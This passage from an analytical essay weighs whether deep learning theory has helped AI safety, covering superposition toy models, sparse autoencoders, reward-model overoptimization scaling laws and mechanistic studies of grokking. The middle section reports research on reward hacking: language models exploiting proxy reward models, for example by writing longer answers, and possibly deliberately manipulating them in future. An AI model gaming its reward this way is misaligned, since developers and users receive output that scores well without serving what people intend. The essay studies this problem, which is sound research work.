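where the penalty, set by $\lambda$, keeps most of the strengths at zero. On artificial data made from known features, the SAE recovered almost exactly the right ones. On a small language model the results were inconclusive. The three wrote that the superposition paper had inspired the work, so for this step the influence is on record. Researchers still cite their post, for instance in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026).

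Sharkey also co-wrote *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) with Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs and Robert Huben. The paper cites the toy model alongside older algorithms for sparse coding. Anthropic published an SAE study, *Towards Monosemanticity*, in October 2023. Hume, Kravec, Lasenby, Schiefer and Olah co-wrote both that study and the toy-model paper. In May 2024 Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. Later work treats this as the standard lineage. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do* (2026), for example, cites the toy model, both 2023 studies and the Claude study.

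Feature superposition is older than this lineage, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. They point to compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics from the 2000s that recovers a long list of numbers from far fewer measurements, provided that most of the numbers are zero. They used one of its theorems to show that, under certain conditions, a toy model that reliably reconstructs inputs with $k$ active features out of $n$ needs on the order of $k\log(n/k)$ dimensions. Under this bound, the maximum number of features for a fixed number of dimensions is proportional to $1/(p\ln(1/p))$, where $p$ is the fraction of the time each feature is active. Lowering $p$ from 10 percent to 1 percent raises that maximum fivefold.

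Sparse coding of language representations also came earlier. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) found that the different senses of a word lie in "linear superposition" within its embedding, the list of numbers a language system uses to represent the word. They also found that sparse coding can approximately recover these senses. *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017) describes the method, which uses a dictionary of 2,000 directions and builds each word from five of them. The clothing senses of "tie" and "bow", for example, should both lie close to a clothing direction. On a test of English word senses, the method did about as well as a competent non-native speaker. Arora and colleagues also explained mathematically why it works, using a model in which a text moves at random from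 topic to topic.

*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021) applies the same idea to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. It uses sparse coding to break a transformer's activations into what it calls a sparse linear superposition of "transformer factors", and cites Arora's group for the precedent. So this method for finding interpretable directions in transformers existed a year before the toy model. The sparse autoencoder also predates the toy model. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) cites lecture notes titled "Sparse autoencoder" that Andrew Ng wrote in 2011.

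The 57 references in the September 2022 version of the toy-model paper include sparse coding work on vision from 1997 and several papers on compressed sensing, but neither the work on word senses by Arora and colleagues at Princeton nor the 2021 transformer study. Some later papers make the connection, including *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), which cites the work on word senses. A missing citation does not prove that an idea had no influence, since people also learn from talks and conversations. Still, the documented path to the SAEs of 2023 runs through the toy model and Sharkey's group, while the Princeton work looks more like an independent discovery of much the same thing.

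The toy model gave a reason to expect more features than dimensions, and therefore to use a large dictionary. It also suggested testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data, where the right answer is known, and tied the problem to safety. It did not supply the algorithm, so "prompted by" would describe its link to SAEs better than "derived from".

### Chan's claim about toy models

Chan wrote that toy models of superposition have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory, and he used the word "derived" in making that claim. He was replying to a reader of *Quick paper review* who found the state of the theory impressive, and he asked whether the insights the reader had in mind had required its mathematical machinery. He added that the productive part of the superposition work did not come from its more mathematical branch, which studies computation in superposition.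 He also said that a toy linear network yields much of μP.

Chan does not name the lab that he says uses SAE variants in production. The closest public match is Anthropic's use of SAE features to assess Claude Opus 4.6. This supports Chan if "production" includes a developer's assessment of a commercial model. Many engineers would instead take the word to mean that an SAE runs while customers use the model, which this example does not show.

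The comparison also requires toy models of superposition to fall outside deep learning theory, but solvable settings are listed first among the five lines of evidence for learning mechanics. Simon and colleagues compare these settings to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, and Chan's own summary of their paper calls them "toy settings that we can analytically solve".

Simon and colleagues do not discuss the superposition model among their solvable settings. Most of their examples are networks that become linear in either their inputs or their weights. They call for more toy models that are nonlinear in both, since the linear ones leave out much of what real networks do. The superposition model is nonlinear in both, but researchers have solved only its smallest cases, and Elhage and colleagues list a more general closed-form solution as an open problem.

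Part of Chan's point still holds even if toy models count as theory. He was criticizing elaborate mathematics, and the history of SAEs is some evidence that a simple model can do more for practice than a large formal apparatus. Simon and colleagues would probably not object, because they advise newcomers to value simplicity and insight over technical complexity. On this reading, the disagreement is about which style of theory to pursue, which is a narrower question than whether theory has contributed anything to safety.

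### Derivation, prediction and reach

One argument for counting the superposition model as theory is that people have derived results from it, including exact losses for small cases, a formula that separates the benefit of a feature from its interference, and a lower bound on the number of dimensions. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Scherlis and colleagues worked out how a model should divide its capacity among features of different importance, and Hänni and colleagues proved that superposition helps networks carry out certain computations efficiently. But researchers found the pentagon and the polysemantic neurons by training small networks and looking at the weights, which are experiments, although on a system that the experimenters designed themselves.

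The model's record on prediction is mixed. It implies that superposition should increase as features become sparser. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of polysemantic neurons rises in later layers, where features such as dog ears are rarer than the simple edges of the early layers. Elhage and colleagues offer this and similar matches as their best validation. However, researchers had already observed these patterns, so the matches show only that the model fits known facts. The later success in finding interpretable features with SAEs is better evidence because it came after the model. But it does not support the toy model specifically, since sparse coding had already found interpretable factors in a transformer in 2021. The toy model also did not predict how many features a given language model should contain, which would have been much riskier.

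The hardest question is how far results from a toy model apply beyond it. Philosophers of science have discussed this in general terms. *Understanding (with) Toy Models* (2018), by Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann, distinguishes embedded toy models from autonomous ones. An embedded model belongs to a well-confirmed wider theory, as a model of a single planet circling the sun belongs to Newton's mechanics. It can show how something actually happens, because we can use the wider theory to identify what the simplification leaves out. An autonomous model has no such theory behind it and often shows only how something could happen. A standard example is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model, in which mild preferences about neighbors produce strongly segregated districts.

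The superposition model is closer to the checkerboard. The mathematics of compressed sensing is secure, but no well-confirmed theory of deep learning establishes which properties of a real network the toy model can leave out. Elhage and colleagues write that it is very unclear what to generalize to real networks. They expect superposition itself to carry over, but suspect that the elegant geometry is partly specific to the toy model. Lecomte and colleagues, whose work *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* also cites, found that polysemantic neurons can arise by accident, through regularization or noise, even when a network has enough dimensions for its features. Finding a polysemantic neuron in a language model therefore doesn't show that the toy model explains it.

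Robert Batterman and Collin Rice are more generous to simple models in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). They argue that a model can explain a real system it barely resembles, provided there are independent reasons to think the differences don't affect the behavior in question. For example, a crude model of particles colliding on a grid can explain how real fluids flow, because the flow hardly depends on the details of the molecules. The superposition model partly meets this condition, since its results look much the same with four times as many features and dimensions. But Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who replicated the work, found that the boundaries between storing, sharing and dropping a feature look quite different when another function replaces the ReLU. Superposition may occur regardless of such details, but its extent depends on them, which matters to anyone trying to list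 all of a network's features.

Neither philosophical account addresses a further difference between the toy model and a real network. Researchers decide what the toy model's features are, but nobody knows a real network's features in advance. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and were not confident in any of them. The toy model therefore starts with a complete list of features, which is what a safety researcher would most like to have for a real network.

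The superposition model is best classed as a limited kind of theory. It is a mathematical account of how superposition can arise, with exact results in the smallest cases. It is not theorem-based theory in the narrow sense, because it does not bound test error. It fits learning mechanics only partly, since most of the analysis is about which solution has the lowest loss, with little about how training proceeds. It does fit Hobbhahn's broad definition.

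Researchers also use the superposition model to test methods, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the model counts as theory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses it to test a new method for decomposing a network's weights. The correct answer in this case is one component for each column of $W$. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) built a new toy model to study the misleading connections that superposition creates between features. The problem had come up in work on real language models, where they regard it as a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single responses to an account of the whole network.

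## Whether fitted empirical laws count as theory

A fitted law has roughly the opposite weakness to a toy model. Researchers know it describes real networks, because they found it by measuring those networks, but they may not know why it holds.

### What a derivation adds

In 1619 Johannes Kepler published a relation he had found in astronomical records. If a planet takes time $T$ to go around the sun at an average distance $a$, then

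$$T^2 = k\,a^3$$

with the same $k$ for every planet. Kepler could only read $k$ off the data. In 1687 Isaac Newton derived the relation from his laws of motion and gravity, which imply that $k=4\pi^2/GM$, where $G$ is the constant of gravity and $M$ is the mass of the sun. Astronomers could then apply the formula to the moons of Jupiter by putting in Jupiter's mass. The derivation also explained why the relation is slightly off, since planets have mass of their own and pull on one another.

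Under Ohm's law, from 1827, the current through a wire is proportional to the voltage. Engineers used it for decades before anyone knew about electrons. They measured the resistance of each material and learned from experience which devices don't obey the law.

Simon and colleagues list both laws among the many that scientists first found as regularities and later traced to deeper principles. They expect the same to happen in deep learning, and they call work that starts from observations and tries to explain them "top-down" theory. But they also want learning mechanics to start from first principles, so that even its temporary assumptions about weights or performance ultimately have an explanation.

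Some of their own examples are closer to that goal than others. In 2020 Papyan and colleagues found that, late in training, a classifier's internal representations of each class cluster around an average, and that the class averages are equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle or regular tetrahedron. By 2021 theorists had shown that this arrangement minimizes a standard loss when training includes a little weight decay. The neural scaling laws, the best-known empirical laws in the field, have no comparable explanation.

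We can remove most of the tension by treating a law that no one has derived as evidence that a theory is possible, but not yet as part of one. Even as evidence, the list of laws is weaker than it looks, because researchers report the regularities they find and tend to leave out measurements that show none. Simon and colleagues themselves warn that most aggregate measurements of networks follow no simple law, or at least appear to follow none until someone plots them against the right quantity.

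### Scaling laws and their exponents

In its simplest form, a neural scaling law gives the loss of a model with $N$ weights as

$$L(N)\approx A\,N^{-b}$$

where researchers fit $A$ and $b$ to measurements. They fit similar formulas for data and computation. If $b$ were 0.1, a model with ten times as many weights would have about 79 percent of the loss, whatever size it started from.

Chan, in his exchange with Vaintrob, dated the first scaling laws to around 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues published their curves for language models. Hestness and colleagues had reported similar curves in 2017, but the earlier date does not weaken Chan's argument, which contrasted the theory of 2016 with that of 2026. Simon and colleagues also cite mathematical work on scaling laws in models that are linear in their weights, the earliest of it from 2007. Theorists were therefore studying such laws in these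 simpler models before anyone had plotted them for deep networks.

Theorists have several candidate explanations for why the loss follows a power law. In one, the inputs to a task vary in $D$ independent ways, and a network with $N$ weights in effect divides the input space into $N$ small regions and approximates the right answer in each. The width of a region then shrinks as $N^{-1/D}$. If the error is proportional to some power of that width, it also falls as a power of $N$, with an exponent inversely proportional to $D$. Other explanations rely on superposition or on power laws already present in the task, and the exponent may also depend on the architecture and the learning rule.

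All of these accounts can produce a power law, so we can't tell which is right from the power law alone. A better test is to calculate the exponent before training anything. In April 2026 Simon and colleagues wrote that no framework could do this reliably across realistic settings, though they saw recent progress in work by Cagnetta and colleagues.

### The law of reward-model overoptimization

Scaling laws mostly concern capability, but the best example of one about a safety problem comes from OpenAI. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer, and then adjust a language model to score well on it. The reward model is only a proxy for what people want. A language model trained too far to raise that score will exploit the reward model's mistakes, for example by writing ever longer answers because longer ones usually scored better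 in the training data.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model, treating its score as the true reward.

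They optimized in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ responses and the researchers keep the one that the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, they change the language model's weights to raise the proxy score. For both methods, they measured how far the optimized model $\pi$ had moved from the starting model $\pi_0$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

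$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

This is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as $\pi$ favors responses that $\pi_0$ would rarely write. For best-of-$n$ there is a simple formula. Let $u$ be the fraction of the starting model's responses that the proxy scores below a given response. For a single response, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ it has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the average of $\ln(nu^{n-1})$ is

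$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Gao and colleagues set the true reward of the starting model to zero and found that these curves fit:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In both formulas, the true reward rises and then falls, while optimization continues to raise the proxy score.

For example, if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ in the best-of-$n$ formula, the true reward is highest where $\alpha-2\beta d=0$. This gives $d=2$ and a KL of 4, or about 147 responses.

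| Responses ($n$) | KL | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these coefficients, ten responses are enough for 83 percent of the possible gain, and a developer who overshoots to 1,000 loses less than 5 percent of that gain. The true reward returns to its starting value only at about 24 million responses.

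Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying different ones. They settled on the best-of-$n$ formula when they had data only up to $n=1{,}000$, then extended the experiment to $n=60{,}000$, where the formula still fit. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite. They kept it because a version with $\ln(1+d)$ extrapolated substantially worse and another needed an extra coefficient.

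In best-of-$n$, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. In reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fit every size, and $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. The researchers compared only two sizes of language model. The larger one gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL.

The gold model's scores are also imperfect. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a muddled definition of a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer. Gao and colleagues note that single questions do not follow the average trend. They say the main limitation of their work is the gap between the labels and what people intend.

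### Why the true reward rises

Later work explains the rising part of the curve best. Suppose that the starting model's scores have a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A standard inequality from information theory then limits the average gain of any optimized model, for every $t>0$, to

$$\text{gain}\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, or about $1.41\,\sigma d$. So no optimization method can do better than a straight line in $d$. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved such a bound for any scores whose extremes are no more common than a normal distribution allows. Such a bound limits how high the curve can go but does not determine the curve.

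In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derived the best possible gain exactly. If a developer maximizes the reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL, the gain is $\lambda$ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. They claim that this disproves the square-root law. For normally distributed scores, however, both divergences equal $\sigma^2/2\lambda^2$, so the gain is $\sigma^2/\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Their result therefore shows that the law is not universal, but confirms it in the most familiar case. In their experiments, best-of-$n$ came close to the limit and two reinforcement learning methods fell well short, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that reinforcement learning uses far more KL.

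Theorists have also revised the KL formula for best-of-$n$. Mroueh showed that in general the formula gives only an upper bound. For example, if the starting model gives the proxy's highest-scoring answer a tenth of the time, the KL cannot exceed $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, however many samples the developer draws. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes deliberately chosen examples in which the standard formula is far from the actual KL.

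### Why it falls again

The simplest model of an imperfect proxy is the true reward plus independent noise. If both have normal distributions with mean zero, a response with proxy score $c$ has an expected true reward of

$$c\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, half the apparent improvement is real. The true reward still rises with the proxy score, so noise of this kind cannot explain a decline. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the decline mainly to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data.

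*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that the result of penalizing KL divergence depends heavily on how common very large errors in the proxy reward are. If they are rare enough, and the proxy's errors are independent of the true reward, a developer who uses the penalty can still achieve large gains in true reward. If they are more common, some models have enormous proxy scores and low KL divergence but hardly any improvement in true reward.

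Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, went further and presented a theorem that the true reward under best-of-$n$ either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. As $n$ grows, selection concentrates on the top of the proxy's ranking, so if the true reward drops near the top, its average must eventually drop too. The theorem is stated for every bounded true reward, but it fails for some. For example, if the true reward of a response at rank $u$ is $1+\sin(\ln(-\ln u))$, the average under best-of-$n$ is about $1+0.52\sin(c-\ln n)$ for some constant $c$, which keeps rising and falling as $n$ grows. The conclusion does hold if the true reward itself turns at most once along the ranking, which is plausible but needs to be checked.

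For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, derived roughly where the turn comes. Suppose that the proxy's scores for correct answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those for wrong answers have $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$, all with normal distributions. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first improves with $n$ and then declines. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

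$$n^\star=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, $n^\star$ is about 23. If the standard deviations differ by 0.3 instead, it is about 260. An error of 0.1 in measuring that difference can therefore change the predicted turning point more than tenfold.

### Data, repeated training and other methods

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. With $M$ comparisons, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

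$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\ \mathrm{KL}\}}$$

so more optimization stops helping once the KL exceeds about $\ln M$. They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak reward and plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0 percent, so this test hardly separates the two. The larger proxies favored the square root more clearly. The derivation yields a ceiling but no decline. In the construction behind it, the proxy scores each response at its expected true reward given the data, and optimizing such a proxy does no harm on average.

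Other researchers can also test predictions derived from the 2022 law. Suppose a developer collects new preferences and retrains the reward model $k$ times, covering a distance $d/k$ in each round. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement learning formula gives an extra true reward of $\beta d\ln k$, so each round adds less than the last. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wolf and colleagues found that retraining slows overoptimization with diminishing gains. This agrees with the direction of the prediction, but many other formulas would also give diminishing gains.

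The reinforcement learning formula has also worked outside the setting in which Gao and colleagues fitted it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It reports that the formula fits the rate at which an AI judge prefers the model's answers, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which studies a different training objective, found severe overoptimization in one size of model at KL values that did not immediately harm a smaller or a larger one. KL alone therefore does not reliably predict when a new system will start to overoptimize.

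### Who deserves credit for the law

The idea is much older than the formula. Gao and colleagues trace it to the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975 and the social scientist Donald Campbell in 1969. It is usually stated as "a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure." That fits any curve on which the proxy diverges from the true objective, so nobody could have used it to choose $n$. In 2020 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed very similar curves in toy environments. In 2022 Bai and colleagues reported that proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$.

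The experiment added the two formulas, the way their coefficients depend on the size of the proxy, and a successful prediction. Credit for the law should go mainly to the experiment and not to the derivations, because most of the derivations came later, as explanations of a curve that Gao and colleagues had already published.

The derivations can still earn credit for what people build with them. Yano and colleagues use their formula for $n^\star$ in a rule that stops sampling early without needing labels for which answers are correct. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for choosing $n$. If a developer adopted either one and its models behaved better, that would be a stronger case for theory than the 2022 law, because the tool depends on the derivation. Crediting the law with safety progress would require a developer that stopped optimizing earlier because of it. Developers already used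 KL penalties before 2022, so a penalty in a training recipe isn't evidence that the law influenced it.

### Prediction without derivation

The best argument for counting the 2022 law as theory is that it predicted something. Many accounts of neural networks only fit known facts, but Gao and colleagues committed to a formula and then tested it at sixty times as many samples. The law is also mathematical, so researchers can calculate its consequences for cases nobody has measured, such as repeated retraining.

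However, the law doesn't explain why it has the form it does, so it gives no way to tell in advance where it will fail. Someone has to measure $\alpha$ and $\beta$ again for each new setup, as engineers had to measure the resistance of each wire. Gao and colleagues warn that the law may break down once models can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not. This case matters most for safety, and a curve fitted to weaker models can't show whether the law holds there.

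The law is best classed as an empirical law with a partial derivation. It belongs to the science of deep learning in Hobbhahn's sense. On the stricter reading of learning mechanics, simpler assumptions now explain the curve's rise, but the particular form of its decline is still supported mainly by the fit. Mroueh's bound is a theorem, so even someone who counts only theorems as theory could credit theory with part of the explanation, though not with the discovery. A count of successes should record the discovery and the explanation separately, because otherwise theory gets credit for the same curve twice, once when someone fits it and again when someone derives it.

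## Whether mechanisms found inside networks count as theory

A fitted law relates quantities that researchers can measure without looking inside the network. A mechanistic finding describes which internal parts compute which quantities and how the network's behavior depends on those parts.

### What a mechanistic finding claims

Suppose a researcher notices that certain neurons in a language model become active whenever the text is French. The model may use those neurons to write French, or their activity may be a side effect of something else. To find out, the researcher can ablate the neurons, which means removing them, for instance by setting their activity to zero. If the model then writes worse French and is otherwise unchanged, its French depended on those neurons. The researcher can also run the opposite test, removing everything except the proposed mechanism and checking whether the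 model still writes French.

Not everyone who uses the word "mechanistic" requires such tests. In *Mechanistic?*, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses. The narrow technical use requires a causal claim, while the broad technical use covers any study of a model's internals. The narrow cultural use refers to a particular research community, and the broad cultural use covers all of interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to a divide between that community and an older one in language processing, which had studied model internals for years under other names. Simon and colleagues likewise note that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. Most researchers work on the assumption that activations encode intermediate variables, that successive layers combine them in circuits, and that the circuits carry out algorithms people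 can understand.

### A transformer that adds on a clock

The most complete example is modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. On a clock with $P$ hours, the sum of $a$ and $b$ is the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $P$. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does this for $P=113$. The second author is Lawrence Chan, the critic of deep learning theory.

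The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it rapidly learned to answer the rest too. This delayed generalization is called grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

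On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60, and so the answer is 2. The transformer does something similar on several circles at once. For each of a few frequencies $k$, it represents $a$ by the cosine and sine of $w_k a$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$, and does the same for $b$. Write $x$ for $w_k a$ and $y$ for $w_k b$. The transformer then combines the cosines and sines with the identity

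$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\,\cos y-\sin x\,\sin y$$

and a matching one for the sine. Finally it gives each candidate answer $c$ a score of about

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Every cosine in this sum equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With frequency 14 alone, the right answer scores 1, but an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one scores about 2.6.

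Nanda and colleagues first found the periodic patterns in the weights and activations, and then tested by intervention whether the network relied on them:

- When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, the loss rose significantly.
- When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 percent.
- When they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, the loss rose by only 3 percent and accuracy did not change.
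- When they blocked the ten directions that carry the five cosines and five sines from the neurons to the output, the loss rose to 5.27. Guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives 4.73.

These tests provide much stronger evidence than a resemblance between a formula and some activations. They leave some of the network unexplained, since 79 neurons did not fit a single frequency well and the formula for the scores does not account for 5 percent of their variation.

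Nanda and colleagues also used the mechanism to study training. They measured how well the network would do at each stage with only the five frequencies, and how well it would do on its training data without them. The network memorized the training data in the first 1,400 passes. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually built the trigonometric mechanism, while the loss on new pairs hardly moved. Performance on new pairs jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorized solution, so the sudden improvement came after most of the useful learning. But they could compute these measures only because they already knew the final mechanism. They had no general way to predict when the jump would come, which a safety researcher would need for advance warning of a new capability.

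### The theory of the same task

In January 2023, the month in which Nanda and colleagues published their paper, Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve the problem in a simpler network. Each hidden neuron adds a cosine of one input to a cosine of the other and squares the result:

$$(\cos A+\cos B)^2=1+\tfrac12\cos 2A+\tfrac12\cos 2B+\cos(A+B)+\cos(A-B)$$

The squaring produces $\cos(A+B)$, which depends on the sum of the two numbers, along with other terms that are unwanted. Gromov gave each neuron random phases, which shift its waves sideways, and constrained them so that the useful terms reinforce one another at the right answer while the rest tend to cancel. The cancellation improves as the network gets wider. He then trained networks and found that they reached approximately these weights. But he did not derive how the weights change during training,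 as *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) points out.

Later that year, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, used Gromov's task and type of network to study which weights a trained network is likely to have. Their learning rule adds random noise at every step, and training continues until the probability of each setting of the weights stops changing. When the network is large, they can use the mean-field approach, which treats each neuron as responding to the average effect of all the others.

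The addition table has a symmetry that simplifies the calculation. If both inputs move around the clock, and the answer moves by the total of the two shifts, the table stays the same. The problem therefore separates into one independent problem for each frequency. Let $\Phi$ be the strength of a given frequency in a neuron, taken to be equal for the two inputs. The negative logarithm of its probability is then, up to a constant,

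$$P\left(\Phi-g\,\Phi^2+\tfrac{\gamma}{3}\Phi^3\right),\qquad g=\frac{2\sigma_a^2P^2}{N\sigma^4}\,a^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of neurons, $\sigma^2$ is the strength of the noise, and $\sigma_a^2$ sets the typical size of the output weights. The size of $a$ is the fraction of the task not yet learned, and $\gamma$ is the strength of an extra penalty on large weights.

Values of $\Phi$ that make this expression low are likely. When $g$ is small, the only minimum is at $\Phi=0$, where neurons carry no particular frequency. As the noise decreases, $g$ grows and a second minimum appears at a positive $\Phi$. The two minima are equally deep when $g=2\sqrt{\gamma/3}$. Some neurons then take on a frequency, as droplets form in cooling vapor. These neurons reduce the remaining error, which lowers $g$ again and keeps the two minima nearly level, so both kinds of neuron coexist over a range of noise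 levels. With $P=401$ and 1,000 neurons, this mixed phase lasted from a noise of about 0.227 down to 0.175, and the error fell by about 30 percent.

The three studies differ in almost every respect except the task:

| | Nanda and colleagues | Gromov | Rubin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | One-layer transformer with attention | Two-layer network, mainly with squared activations | Two-layer network with squared activations |
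| Loss | Cross-entropy, which penalizes low probability on the right answer | Mean squared error | Mean squared error |
| Learning rule | AdamW with strong weight decay | Plain gradient descent; other rules also tried | Noisy gradient descent with weight decay, run to equilibrium |
| Data | 30 percent of the table | Part of the table, typically about half | The whole table |
| How the Fourier solution was obtained | By inspecting and intervening on a trained network | By writing down weights, then comparing trained networks | By calculating which weights are probable |

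### Whether the theory gives the mechanism for free

Dmitry Vaintrob has argued that interpretability was not needed here. In *Mean field sequence*, Vaintrob and Lauren write that even without Nanda's work, researchers would have obtained the algorithm "for free" from a mean-field analysis of a related infinitely wide network.

The symmetry argument supports this claim. A physicist who sees that a problem is unchanged by shifts will try Fourier waves without having looked inside a transformer. Rubin and colleagues also checked that waves solve the task and calculated when a network would adopt them.

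However, Rubin and colleagues chose the extra penalty in their derivation, with strength $\gamma$, partly so that the frequencies would separate cleanly, although they report qualitatively similar results with a more natural penalty. Their calculation also treats every frequency alike, while the transformer Nanda and colleagues studied used only five of the 56 available. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that simple one-layer networks without attention typically use all the frequencies, while transformers use far fewer. The theory therefore gives the trigonometric idea but not the particular circuit that Nanda and colleagues found.

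Dmitry and Lauren acknowledge that the loss differs and that the networks may use different mechanisms, known as the "clock" and the "pizza", though they say both kinds of network can be modified to use either one. The clock mechanism multiplies cosines and sines to add the angles, while the pizza mechanism works from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. Dmitry and Lauren also describe the theory of modular addition as verified by experiment to extremely high precision, and as predicting the fraction of the data at which generalization begins. The 2023 paper supports neither statement. Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks to test their approach on another task, learning a cubic polynomial. For modular addition, they solved their equations numerically and noted that the results agreed with Gromov's experiments. They used the whole addition table, so there were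 no unseen pairs for the network to generalize to.

The order of events also supports crediting interpretability. Nanda and Lieberum published a first account of the mechanism, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, on 15 August 2022. Gromov reports that an earlier blog post claimed the algorithm of a single-layer transformer could be reverse-engineered. Rubin and colleagues cite both Gromov and Nanda. Everyone in this sequence who derived the Fourier solution could already have read about it. Simon and colleagues have good reason to promote theory, yet they count the role of Fourier features in such tasks among the interpretability discoveries that stimulated theoretical work.

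The interpretability study also drew on theory. The idea of a progress measure, a quantity that improves smoothly before a sudden change in behavior, came from Barak and colleagues (2022), who had proved for another task that training gradually strengthens a hidden mechanism. Nanda and colleagues found their own progress measures by inspecting the network.

Theorists have since tried to fill some of the gaps. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyzes how a two-layer network learns the task under cross-entropy, the kind of loss used to train the transformer. Researchers still dispute the physical analogy. According to *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026), some interpret grokking as a slow relaxation like that of glass, with no phase transition. Nanda's finding of gradual progress does not refute Rubin and colleagues, because he followed one network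 through training while they compared networks trained with different amounts of noise.

### Physics, biology and two camps

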